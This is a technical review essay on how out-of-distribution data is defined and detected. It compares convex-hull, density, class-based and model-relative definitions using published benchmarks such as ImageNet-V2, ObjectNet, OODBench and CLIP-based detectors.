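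With many dimensions, the hull is far too small. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) builds on a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones goes to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is smaller. For 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. A collection of 5.85 billion, the size of LAION-5B, would be below the threshold at about 78 dimensions or more. The theorem concerns the limit of large d, so these figures are only a rough guide, but even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions.

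The reason is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume is in the outer 5% of the radius. New points therefore tend to land near the surface, where they easily fall outside the hull of the earlier ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that if "extrapolation" means predicting outside the hull, then generalizing in high dimensions requires extrapolation even when the training and test data come from the same distribution.

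Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They passed ImageNet photographs through a trained network that represents each one by 512 numbers, then kept only some of those numbers, chosen at random. When they kept 10 numbers, 90% of the test images were inside the hull of a million training images. That share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

Even if images vary in only a few meaningful ways, and so lie on a low-dimensional surface within the larger space, Balestriero and colleagues show that the hull definition still fails when that surface is curved. If 1,000 training points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, their hull is a polygon. Any new point on the circle lies outside it unless it coincides with a training point, even though the nearest training point is at most about 0.003 away. Similarly, the embeddings used by Sun and colleagues all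 have length 1, so they lie on the surface of a sphere, and a new embedding can't be inside the hull unless it is identical to an old one. The hull definition would reject practically every new image there, while nearest-neighbour distance still separates familiar images from strange ones.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, defends the view that networks mostly interpolate. He trained classifiers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. To flatten the surface on which the data lie, he then compressed the 128 numbers in each classifier's last hidden layer with an autoencoder, a network that learns to squeeze its input into a few numbers and rebuild the input from them. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in that compressed space most test images were inside the convex hull of the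 training set. So the same image can be inside or outside the hull of the same training set, depending on the space in which one draws the hull.

But Bonnasse-Gahot agrees with Balestriero and colleagues that being inside the hull does not determine whether a prediction is reliable. He found that accuracy was more strongly related to how close a test case was to training examples. Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021) found supporting evidence in chemistry. In *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, they studied models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on each one. With 10 to 20 dimensions, almost every test case was outside the hull, except in some datasets where a fair number were inside because they were identical to training cases. Predictions outside the hull could still be accurate, and errors in the predicted forces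 tended to grow as the density of training points around the test case fell.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023) draw a hull around whole distributions instead of points in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*. Their training data come from several "environments", such as photographs and paintings. They count a new environment as OOD only if it differs by more than a set amount from every possible mixture of the training environments, so an environment the model has never seen can be ID. In one experiment, they trained classifiers on pictures of birds and cats, some upright and some rotated by 60 degrees. As the training set grew, errors fell steadily on pictures at new angles not far from those two, but not on strongly rotated ones. Curation also has a different effect under this definition. If each of the two clusters is an environment, repeating the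 small one 200 times only produces another mixture of the two, so the line doesn't move. But someone has to divide the training data into environments to use this definition, and a web crawl isn't already divided that way.

### What a detector is now looking for

Under the density definition, some training items are OOD. If the threshold is set to keep 95% of the data, the remaining 5% is OOD even when the dataset contains nothing unusual. That would be about 64,000 of ImageNet-1K's 1.28 million training images and about 290 million of the pairs in LAION-5B. A fixed value of λ would avoid this quota, but it is hard to say what the value should be.

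Conversely, inputs from outside the dataset can be ID, whether or not they show a familiar class. One detector accepted the fur seals in NINCO because the classifier mistook them for sea lions. If those photographs lie among many photographs of sea lions, they are ID under the density definition, so the detector was right to accept them by that definition, even though the classifier has no correct label for them. Someone who wants to catch unfamiliar species would need the class-based definition, or an embedding that separates the two animals.

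The table shows how the definitions classify four inputs to a system trained on ImageNet-1K. The density classifications assume an embedding that places similar-looking images close together.

| Input | By source | By class | By density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training photograph with few others like it | ID | ID | OOD |
| A photograph of a tabby cat from another collection, similar to many training photographs | OOD | ID | ID |
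| A pencil sketch of a tabby cat | OOD | ID | Probably OOD |
| A fur seal that looks like many of the sea lions | OOD | OOD | Probably ID |

Density also makes the distinction a matter of degree, because it varies smoothly, whereas whether an image came from a particular dataset is a yes-or-no question. In the two-cluster example, the density is 0.066 at 1.9 and 0.054 at 2.0. The threshold of 0.0575 falls between them, so the first point is ID and the second OOD, although the training data supports them almost equally well. The points 2.0 and 8 are both OOD, although the density at 2.0 is more than 100 times higher. The density score is therefore more informative than the ID or OOD verdict. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025) illustrate this contrast in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, where the convex-hull maps are divided into a green region and a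 red one, while the density maps shade gradually from green to red.

Most importantly, a high OOD score now means that training data are sparse near the input, not that the input came from somewhere else. In the earlier example of two overlapping bell curves, where only 1% of inputs come from outside the training process, an input of 2 very probably came from the training process, so the best guess under the source definition is ID. But the training distribution's density at 2 is 0.054, just below the 95% threshold of 0.058, so the input is OOD under the density definition. It would still be OOD if half of all inputs came from outside the training process. Density is more relevant for deciding whether the training data give any basis for a prediction, but detecting that a camera has been swapped for a different model requires the probability that an input came from another source.

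### A test on ImageNet

In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025) tested a density method called Embedding Density, both as a guide to which predictions to trust and as a conventional OOD detector.

1. A separate network computes an embedding for each of ImageNet-1K's training images. The best results mostly came from DINOv2, which learned from 142 million images without labels.
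2. For each new image, the method looks up the nearest training embeddings.
3. If at least N of them are within a distance L, it accepts the classifier's prediction. Otherwise it discards the prediction.

Kazanskii and Kasianov chose N and L using three-quarters of ImageNet-V2, a later test set whose makers tried to repeat ImageNet's original collection process. They then tested the method on the remaining quarter and on about 10,000 images from ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. They used only the ObjectNet classes that are also in ImageNet.

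For many of the networks they tried, the best N was 1, so a single close training image was enough. This rule counts examples instead of measuring their share of the data, so it differs slightly from p(x) ≥ λ. With N and L fixed, adding training images can only enlarge the accepted region. In the two-cluster example, a billion draws would leave no gaps near 8, so a rule of this kind would accept the centre of the small cluster. The choice between counts and shares could matter a great deal for web-scale data, because a rare subject may appear in thousands of images and still be a tiny fraction of the whole.

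Kazanskii and Kasianov found that discarding predictions in sparse regions improved accuracy. They varied the share of images kept from 10% to 100% and measured accuracy on those that remained. One of the classifiers, DeiT-Base, was right on 69.6% of the full set of ImageNet-V2 test images. Discarding predictions raised its average accuracy to about 83%, which was 45% of the largest possible gain. On ObjectNet, it was right on only 26.9% of the images, and its average accuracy rose to about 43%, or 21% of the largest possible gain. The ObjectNet gain also varied widely between groups of classes. When MobileNet-V2 replaced DINOv2 as the embedding network, the gain on ImageNet-V2 fell from 45% to 19% of the maximum.

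The method looked much weaker as a conventional detector. Kazanskii and Kasianov labelled ImageNet-1K images as ID and all images from the other two sets as OOD. The AUROC was 0.851 for ObjectNet but only 0.587 for ImageNet-V2, not far above guessing. Three established detectors also scored only between 0.57 and 0.62 on ImageNet-V2.

Under the source definition, an AUROC of 0.587 is a failure, because the detector can barely separate ImageNet-V2 from ImageNet, which is a different dataset. Under the class-based definition, the test makes little sense, because both datasets show ImageNet classes, so all their images should count as ID. Under the density definition, the score may be about right. If the training data supports two sets of images equally well, a perfect measure of density gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A higher AUROC would mean the detector was responding to something other than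 density.

FPR95 shows the same pattern, at 90% for ImageNet-V2 and 44% for ObjectNet. On the usual definition, a threshold that rejects 5% of ImageNet images therefore rejects about 10% of ImageNet-V2 and 56% of ObjectNet. ImageNet-V2 would then have about twice the share of thinly supported images that ImageNet has, but most of its images would be well supported, which is plausible for a dataset designed to imitate ImageNet.

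The accuracy results are evidence that the distances detect something, despite their near-chance score at separating ImageNet-V2 from ImageNet. Within ImageNet-V2, the same distances helped to separate the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, so they carry information about individual images.

The small difference in density between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 may not reflect everything that changed. Sun and colleagues' ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, was right on 75.1% of ImageNet's own test images, while the ResNet-50 that Kazanskii and Kasianov used was right on 67.6% of the images from ImageNet-V2. The two networks were trained separately, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of more than seven points suggests that ImageNet-V2 is harder for this kind of classifier.

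## The view that the line depends on the model

Anyone who relies on a classifier will care about the extra mistakes it seems to make on ImageNet-V2, whatever the images' density under the training distribution. Under the model-relative definition, which starts from such mistakes, an input is OOD for a model that has not learned to handle it, wherever the input came from. The same image can then be ID for one network and OOD for another, even if both were trained on the same data.

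In their survey, Yang and colleagues offer a similar wording alongside their class-based one, describing OOD detection as looking for samples to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Tests can show where a model fails to generalize, but the people who deploy it decide which inputs it should refuse, as with the medical systems that should turn away unusual scans. Work on the model-relative definition mostly concerns inputs to which the model can't generalize.

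### Sorting inputs by the model's answer

Averly and Chao turn the idea into a rule. A detector should accept an input if the deployed classifier labels it correctly and reject it otherwise. The detector should therefore reject all photographs of unfamiliar classes, because the classifier has no correct label for them. For sketches of familiar classes and ordinary test images, the decision depends on whether the classifier labels each image correctly.

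This view offers an answer to the dispute over covariate shift. Averly and Chao point out that researchers who count every shifted image as ID in effect assume a classifier that classifies them all correctly, while those who count every shifted image as OOD assume one that gets them all wrong and makes no mistakes on ordinary images. Real classifiers fall in between, as their accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet shows. The two CLIP models received the ImageNet class names but were not trained on ImageNet.

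| Test set | ResNet-50 | CLIP, ResNet-50 version | CLIP, larger version (ViT-L/14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (newer photographs) | 72.4% | 59.5% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1% | 35.5% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 36.2% | 60.6% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen for difficulty) | 0.0% | 22.8% | 70.7% |

By subtraction, at least 24% of the ImageNet-R images are OOD for the ordinary ResNet-50 and ID for the CLIP model of similar size. On ImageNet-V2, at least 13% are ID for the ResNet-50 and OOD for the CLIP model. Neither model's ID region contains the other's, so greater robustness isn't simply an expansion of the same region. The table contains a zero because Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A by discarding every photograph that their ResNet-50 classifiers got right.

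The rule also changes how to interpret a detector's score. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary ImageNet images, maximum softmax probability accepted 71.6% of ImageNet-R for the ResNet-50 and 92.3% for the CLIP model. If every rendition counts as OOD, the detector works much worse with CLIP. But CLIP classified 60.6% of those images correctly, so accepting many of them was right. Images that were misclassified but accepted make up at least 32% of ImageNet-R for CLIP and at least 35% for the ResNet-50. Both figures are bad, but they are not evidence that the detector works much worse with CLIP.

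### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues go further and abandon OOD detection as the goal. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and argue that a safety monitor should detect inputs outside it. On their account, researchers adopted OOD detection as a proxy for this task because they believed that a network's abilities match the contents of its training set.

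To test how well OOD detection stands in for detecting a classifier's errors, Guérin and colleagues assembled 27 OOD test sets for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN. A third of the sets contained new classes, a third contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and a third contained adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes that make a network fail. They then simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the ID and OOD labels. Even on the new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the classifiers' errors. On the altered and attacked images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

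The 93% figure depends on how many OOD images the test contains, and may overstate how well the detector works. Suppose the CIFAR-10 network, which has an error rate of 4.81%, receives 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 of new classes. It makes 481 errors on the familiar images and gets all the new ones wrong, so a perfect OOD detector catches 95% of all errors. If only 100 of 10,000 images show new classes, the network makes 100 errors on those and about 476 on the rest. The same detector then catches only 17% of errors, because most errors occur on familiar images when new classes are rare.

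Real detectors also have the opposite fault. In their work on ImageNet-OOD, Yang and colleagues set each of seven detectors to reject 75% of images from unfamiliar classes. All seven then rejected significantly more of the correctly classified images when those images were corrupted or artistic versions of ImageNet classes.

Guérin and colleagues also found that detectors rank differently on the two goals, so a developer who picks a monitor by its OOD score may not get the best one for catching errors. Their last experiment concerned the training set. One of their networks misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images on which it had trained. These images are ID by source but outside the model's scope, so it makes little sense to give them to a monitor as examples of safe inputs. Guérin and colleagues tested a simple monitor that draws the smallest possible box around the training embeddings.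 Leaving out the misclassified images raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms. The gain was small but consistent across 54 combinations of test set and network.

### Gaps inside the covered domain

Engineers who certify self-driving cars and other autonomous systems begin with the operational design domain, the conditions in which they commit to showing that the system is safe. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) draws this domain as a region C within W, everything the system could meet in the world. The model covers a part of C called M, which has holes, labeled B, where the model has learned too little or the wrong thing.

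They illustrate the regions with a traffic-sign detector for a car intended for the European market.

- A Chinese traffic sign lies outside C, since nobody undertook to make the car safe on Chinese roads.
- A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images may lie inside C but outside M, because the data were too thin for the model to learn it.
- Another sign may fall into B because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and the resulting model never learned that sign.

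Hodge and colleagues call both European signs OOD with respect to the model, although both lie inside the domain the car must handle. The rare sign is in the training set with a correct label, so it is ID by source and by class.

The diagram separates two causes of failure that a list of errors would mix together. The developers should collect more pictures of the sign if they had too few, but more pictures may not help if the training went wrong. The distinction is not sharp, though, because a model trained with a better method might have learned the rare sign from the few pictures available.

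The diagram also differs from Averly and Chao's rule in one respect. If the car happens to read a Chinese sign correctly, their rule accepts the image because the answer is right. Hodge and colleagues still place it outside the design domain, and the car's safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe, gives no assurance about the next such sign.

### A separate threshold for each model

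A classifier with a fixed list of classes is either right or wrong. Vision-language models such as CLIP have no such list and instead compute how similar an image is to any phrase a user supplies. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, propose a model-relative line for them and test it with a benchmark called OODConceptBench. They set the line separately for each model:

1. They take 2,000 ordinary images, 500 from each of four older datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-100.
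2. The model computes the similarity between each image and 553 phrases that name the benchmark's concepts. Luo and colleagues keep the highest value for each image.
3. They sort the 2,000 values and use the 1,901st smallest as the threshold. Another image of the same ordinary kind then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it.
4. The model computes the similarity between each benchmark image and the phrase for its own concept. If the result is above the threshold, the model has recognized the concept. If not, the pair is OOD for that model.

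Each model needs its own threshold because raw similarities aren't comparable. The thresholds ran from about 0.10 to 0.58.

The benchmark covers 560 concepts in seven categories, including fictional things, concepts that have changed over time, fine-grained textures and unusual viewpoints. Luo and colleagues gathered images by web search and with image generators, then used a CLIP model to remove those close to ImageNet's classes or to a set of rarer concepts, which left 30,752 images. A harder subset consists of the 14,285 images that the same CLIP model scored as least similar to their own phrases.

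Across 37 models, recognition ranged from 1.3% to 79.8% on the full set and from 0.5% to 59.6% on the hard subset. Newer models were not reliably better. Average recognition on the hard subset rose from 51.4% for 2024 models to 52.4% for 2025 models, but it fell in five of the seven categories. The two groups contain only three and four models, so the comparison is weak evidence of a trend.

A conventional test could not have detected the difference between the two sets. When Luo and colleagues treated pet photographs as ID, the AUROC was 0.830 for the full set and 0.831 for the hard subset. With CIFAR-100 as ID, it was 0.395 and 0.402, which is worse than guessing. The AUROC depended heavily on the ID dataset and hardly at all on which images the models recognized.

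But falling below the threshold is weaker evidence than a wrong answer, because the calibration limits how often ordinary images exceed the threshold but not how often correct pairs fall below it. A model could give the right phrase a higher similarity than all 552 others and still score below the threshold.

The choice of CLIP as a filter also affects the results. The model that selected the hard subset had a recognition rate of 60.5% on the full set and 15.0% on the subset, a drop of more than 45 points. Models released in 2022 dropped by about 25 points on average. All five models from 2021 are versions of OpenAI's CLIP, so they probably share some of the filter's weaknesses. This may explain why the improvement from 2021 to 2022 was 26 points on the hard subset but only 12 on the full set.

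### Categories seen but poorly learned

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines OOD by whether training taught the model enough about an object as it appears in a given image, rather than by whether the object's category was in the training data. For example, a model may miss a bicycle leaning against a wall at the edge of a street scene, even though bicycles are a familiar category. Two kinds of object count as OOD: those incidental to the scene, and those in an unusual form. Lin and colleagues reason that training on images and captions concentrates on the main objects, so the model learns much less about the others.

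To find such objects automatically, they use pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more likely a description c becomes once one has seen the image x:

PMI(x, c) = log [p(c | x) / p(c)].

Suppose one caption in a thousand mentions a bicycle. If an image raises that chance to one in ten, the ratio is 100 and the PMI is about 4.6. If it raises the chance to only two in a thousand, the ratio is 2 and the PMI is about 0.7. Lin and colleagues show that a model trained like CLIP would rank descriptions of an image by their PMI if it reached the optimum, so they use the model's similarity score as a substitute for PMI.

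A model flags an object as an OOD candidate if it scores the object below 0.05 or ranks another category above it. Lin and colleagues applied this test with CLIP and BLIP-2 to everyday photographs and street scenes. They put objects flagged by only one model into an easier OOD set and objects flagged by both into a harder one, for a total of about 40,000 items. For each object, they asked ten vision-language models whether the image contains it and, separately, whether the image does not contain it, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%.

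GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, correctly answered 92.0% of the ID questions, 73.4% of the easier OOD questions and 65.1% of the harder ones. InternVL2.5, an open model, fell from 91.7% to 58.5%, not far above guessing. All ten models are well behind today's best, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern is still informative because the categories were common and these models handled them well in other images.

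It is less clear that poor learning is the cause. Lin and colleagues' derivation implies that even a perfectly trained model would give a background bicycle a low score, because captions seldom mention one. A low score may therefore reflect what captions leave out, or an object only a few pixels wide, as much as a gap in what the model learned. The wrong answers are better evidence of a gap, but they don't show whether the model learned the object badly or the object is hard to see.

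Lin and colleagues used two scoring models partly because accuracy was lowest with two. It was highest with one, and for most tested models it rose again with three. This is also a questionable way to design a test meant to measure how badly models do. But replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other scoring models changed accuracy by at most about two points, so the weaknesses that the benchmark exposes are probably common to many models.

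### A line that moves with every model

A test set can go out of date if its definition of out-of-distribution data is tied to one model. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O from images in the larger ImageNet collection that show none of the 1,000 standard classes. They kept those that a ResNet-50 assigned to a standard class with high confidence, then picked 2,000 clear ones by hand. They reported that networks not used in the selection also did poorly on these images, and that one scored close to chance.

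Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv later tested 525 classifiers on ImageNet-O in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (2023). Every other model did better than the ResNet-50, and many did quite well. The two results are compatible, since networks can share some weaknesses without sharing all of them. But ImageNet-O clearly overstates how hard such images are in general, and a low score on it partly measures how much a model resembles a ResNet-50.

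Galil and colleagues build a new test for each model. They start with thousands of classes outside ImageNet-1K and compute the model's average confidence on 150 images of each. High confidence means the class is hard to detect as out-of-distribution. They sort the classes by this figure, take groups of 1,000 at eleven levels of difficulty, and test the model on 50 other images from each class. At the highest level, detection was near chance for every model. Some of the hardest cases would trouble people too. All the classifiers labeled more than half of the viceroy butterflies as monarchs, which look almost identical.

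In this scheme only the difficulty depends on the model. The line is based on classes, so a viceroy is OOD for all 525 classifiers because none of them has the label. Under Averly and Chao's rule, the line itself depends on the model. They could argue that a robust model ought to accept sketches and a weak one ought to reject them, so a fixed line would be wrong for one of the two. That is convincing for a monitor attached to one model, but it leaves researchers without a fixed set of OOD images on which to compare models.

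The line can move while the model stays the same. When Lin and colleagues asked Google's Gemini to work through the question step by step, its accuracy on the harder OOD set rose from 63.5% to 73.5%. The same request lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the ID set from 92.0% to 78.1%. If handling an input means answering correctly, the "model" in the definition has to include the prompt.

### Is this only error prediction?

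If every wrong answer makes its input OOD, the term loses much of its use as an explanation. "The model failed because the input was OOD" would mean only that the model failed because it failed. Density doesn't have this problem, because one can measure it without knowing whether the answer was right. Rejecting images in sparse regions improves accuracy, which suggests that low density can still help to predict errors.

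The rule also gives odd results on ordinary data. Sun and colleagues' ResNet-50 misclassified 24.9% of ImageNet's own test images, so those images would be OOD for it. Some of them are presumably ambiguous photographs for which the network chose a defensible label other than the official one.

Guérin and colleagues accept that they are predicting errors and consider this the right goal. Averly and Chao likewise present their rule as an extension of selective classification, in which a model declines ordinary inputs when its confidence is low. They argue that a person needs to step in whether an image is foreign, hard or ambiguous. They also found that setting the threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID images, instead of 95% of all ID images, improved the detection of unfamiliar classes for every method they tried. The stricter threshold rejects more ID images, but the model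 misclassifies most of the additional ones.

Their results also suggest that detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar classes are different tasks. Maximum softmax probability was generally the best of five methods at finding misclassified images of familiar classes, whether or not the images were shifted. The best method for detecting unfamiliar classes varied with the classifier. A developer who uses one name for both tasks could overlook that they may need different detectors.

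The rule also requires a correct answer for every input. A model trained to match images with captions has no single correct output for most images, so one of the two 2026 benchmarks used a similarity threshold instead, and the other used yes-or-no questions. For models whose training data are secret, Lin and colleagues even treat the drop in accuracy as evidence that the images are OOD, which doesn't account for images that are familiar but hard.

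### Right answers by luck

A network that guesses at random among ten classes will correctly classify about a tenth of any balanced set of images. Averly and Chao's rule would count those images as ID, although the network has learned nothing about them. The rule treats a correct answer as proof that the model can handle an input, but a correct answer is only evidence of that.

Guérin and colleagues describe an alternative definition that largely avoids the problem, though they don't adopt it for their monitors. Under this definition, a set of images is OOD for a model if the model's accuracy on the set falls below a limit the user chooses. With a limit of 80%, the first step in their brightening test would narrowly count as in-distribution, and the second would be clearly OOD.

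However, this definition applies only to sets of images, and whether a set counts as ID depends on how one groups the images. Suppose a model is right on 95% of photographs and 20% of sketches. Its expected accuracy on a set of 90 photographs and 10 sketches is 87.5%, and the set is ID, although the sketches alone would be OOD. A monitor that checks whether to trust the model on the next image can't use the definition until the image has been assigned to a set.

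One could instead test whether the model stays right when the input changes slightly. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a classifier whose answer varied erratically between frames of a swimming alligator, which it labeled a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel, among other things. If it had named the alligator correctly in one frame, few people would conclude that it had learned to handle that frame but not the next. Requiring correct answers on most of the nearby frames would rule out most lucky guesses and still let us judge the model on a single scene, but someone would have to decide which changes count as slight.

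## The view that web-scale data leave no fixed line

Applying any of the definitions so far requires knowing what the model learned from, which classes it should identify, or which answers are right. Some researchers doubt that anyone knows enough of this about models trained on web crawls to draw a fixed line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. Their argument has four parts.

1. The training data are too large to inspect, and many developers keep them secret.
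2. The data have no list of categories, so nobody can say what they leave out.
3. The items in a test set, or near-copies of them, may already be in the training data.
4. A model passes through several stages of training with different data, so "the training distribution" could mean any of them.

In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) present an OOD detector for text and list three obstacles to using it on large language models: the training data are secret, OOD text is hard to find when the ID text is so broad, and the ID distribution is ambiguous when training has several phases. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, say that training on such broad data has made the boundary between ID and OOD data "blurry".

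The size and secrecy of training sets make a line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data hard to find, but one could still exist. Researchers with full access to a developer's training files and enough computing power could check whether a test question was in them. They would still have to decide how finely to divide the categories and which stage of training to compare the question with.

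### What nobody can check

When a model's training data are secret, researchers have to guess whether a task is ID. *Continual Learning with Foundation Models* (2022) compared how pretrained image models learn new tasks, and sorted the tasks by whether their classes appear in the pretraining data. Bird photographs counted as ID because ImageNet has many bird classes. Cars196, a set with classes such as "Acura TL Sedan 2012", counted as OOD because a network trained on ImageNet learns to tell cars from other things but not one car model from another. The researchers left CLIP out of this comparison because they didn't know exactly what data it was trained on. They noticed that CLIP was exceptionally accurate on Cars196, and inferred that its training data probably included those classes. That inference is reasonable, but it can't then be used to explain CLIP's accuracy, because it was drawn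 from that accuracy.

The Acura also shows why open-ended categories make it hard to tell whether an image is in-distribution, even when the data are public. The photograph's category is familiar if it is "car" but unfamiliar if it is the model and year. A classifier's list of classes fixes the level of detail, but web captions use every level, from "nice car" to a full model name.

Open collections are easier to search but still too large to read. At one second per item, reviewing LAION-5B's 5.85 billion pairs would take about 185 years. Random samples can miss many examples of the same kind. If 10,000 randomly chosen items include none of a certain kind, we can be 95% confident only that the kind makes up less than about 0.03% of the collection, which in LAION-5B could still mean about 1.75 million examples. Software can look for a particular image and its near-copies, and Lin and colleagues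 used estimates of overlap with open models' training data to argue that their test images were OOD. But such a search needs a rule for what counts as overlap, and it can find only what someone thought to look for.

A test also measures something different when its data were already in the model's training set. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that a drop in a pretrained model's accuracy may reflect the gap between the test data and all the model's training data, including its pretraining data. That gap could be much smaller than the one between the test data and the small training set named in the experiment. A model that does well may simply be making better use of its pretraining data.

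On this view, common practice can look strange. In *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023) tested CLIP models trained on 400 million or 2 billion captioned images, with ImageNet as the ID dataset. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would make up 0.06% of the larger collection, which very probably also held many pictures like the OOD ones. The experiment makes sense only if "ID" means "like ImageNet", regardless of what CLIP has seen.

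### Making text that is almost certainly new

Researchers can avoid the problem by training a small model on data so restricted that they know what is missing. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) did this in *At the Edge of Understanding* because they found it hard to define truly out-of-distribution data for language models with vast pretraining sets.

1. They started with TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by OpenAI's GPT-4, which they expected to contain no typos.
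2. They trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, on 650 million tokens of these stories and nothing else. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the software split words into pieces.
3. They put a single typo into a chosen share of the words in other TinyStories texts, without changing the words' length.
4. They examined the model's internal vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each vector from a small number of "features" out of several thousand. They counted how many different features each text activated.

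The number of features the text activated rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words, and was nearly 30% higher than for clean text when every word contained a typo. Suresh and colleagues also computed a score that combines unusual features with the error in rebuilding the vectors. It averaged 528 for clean text and 569 when half the words had typos. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of the training text. So even when a property of the text is known to be absent from the training data, there is no obvious place to draw a line in the model's response to it.

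The set-up is very clean, although we expect no typos only because of how GPT-4 writes, and changing a letter can turn one correct word into another. They also added typos to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and gave it to larger models, but those results are harder to interpret. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

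Suresh and colleagues also call these questions OOD, but the web is full of typos, so the reason for considering them new to the small model does not apply here. The errors also don't quite follow the pattern we would expect if they depended on distance from the training data. GPT-4o mini lost 7.3 points when the first 5% of words were misspelled and only another 6.1 points when the share rose to 75%. Some of the loss may come from typos that made questions harder for any reader to understand.

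### A list of names in place of a distribution

For CLIP and similar models, the user's list of class names usually substitutes for a training distribution. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) base a detector called maximum concept matching on this list.

1. The user lists the class names, and the program puts each into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a cat".
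2. The program computes the cosine similarity sᵢ between CLIP's vectors for the image and for each sentence i.
3. The detector applies the softmax function to the similarities and keeps the largest result:

S = max over i of exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ),

where τ is a constant that Ming and colleagues usually set to 1.

4. If S is below a threshold, the image is OOD.

With the earlier list of "cat" and "dog", a photograph of a cat might have similarities of 0.30 and 0.20, which gives an S of 0.525. A photograph of a zebra might have similarities of 0.20 and 0.19, which gives an S of 0.502. The zebra photograph matches both names about equally badly, and a threshold between the two scores rejects it. If the user adds "zebra" to the list, the photograph becomes ID, although neither it nor CLIP has changed.

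This definition is practical, and the detector works well. With ImageNet-1K's class names as the list, its AUROC averaged 0.915 on the four OOD collections that Huang and Li assembled. With a list of car models, it accepted fewer than one in a thousand of the OOD images at the usual threshold. Longer lists were harder, as they had been for ordinary classifiers, and FPR95 rose from 0.3% with ten ImageNet classes to 33% with a hundred.

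But a list of names doesn't show whether the model's training data included the things it should reject, which can matter a great deal. In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained only a final layer to classify CIFAR-100 images. They then tested the networks on photographs from ImageNet's test and validation sets, and on low-resolution pictures of scenes that looked unlike ImageNet. Neither group showed CIFAR-100 classes, so both were OOD by the list. The table gives the AUROC of maximum softmax probability for two networks of the same design.

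| Pretraining on ImageNet | Unfamiliar scenes | ImageNet-like photographs |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.739 | 0.895 |
| Without labels (iBOT) | 0.797 | 0.555 |

The network pretrained without labels was better at rejecting unfamiliar images but close to chance at rejecting familiar ones. Miyai and colleagues explain that training with labels packs each ImageNet class into a tight cluster, which tends to fall outside the regions that the final layer assigns to CIFAR-100 classes. Training without labels spreads the images out, and some fall inside those regions. Pretraining therefore largely determined which OOD images the network accepted, even though the definition ignores it. A developer could not have spotted the problem from ordinary accuracy, because the network pretrained without labels was also slightly better at classifying CIFAR-100 images.

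Names also don't determine whether to accept an image that shows several things. *GL-MCM* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier methods assumed a single object in the centre of the picture. If "dog" is on the list and the photograph shows a dog beside a bicycle, some users will want to accept it and others won't. The paper's method adds scores for parts of the image so that it can serve either kind of user, but each user still has to decide whether to accept such images.

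A further difficulty is setting the threshold without ID images. Miyai and colleagues' 2024 survey defines "zero-shot" detection as using no ID images in either training or use. Ming and colleagues' method meets this definition until step 4, where they set the threshold so that about 95% of ID images pass. Someone who has only a list of class names cannot set the threshold this way.

### Ordinary in one stage, missing from another

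Developers usually pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, then fine-tune it on a narrower task or on example conversations, and often add safety training that teaches it what to refuse. An input can be common in the data for one stage and absent from the data for the next.

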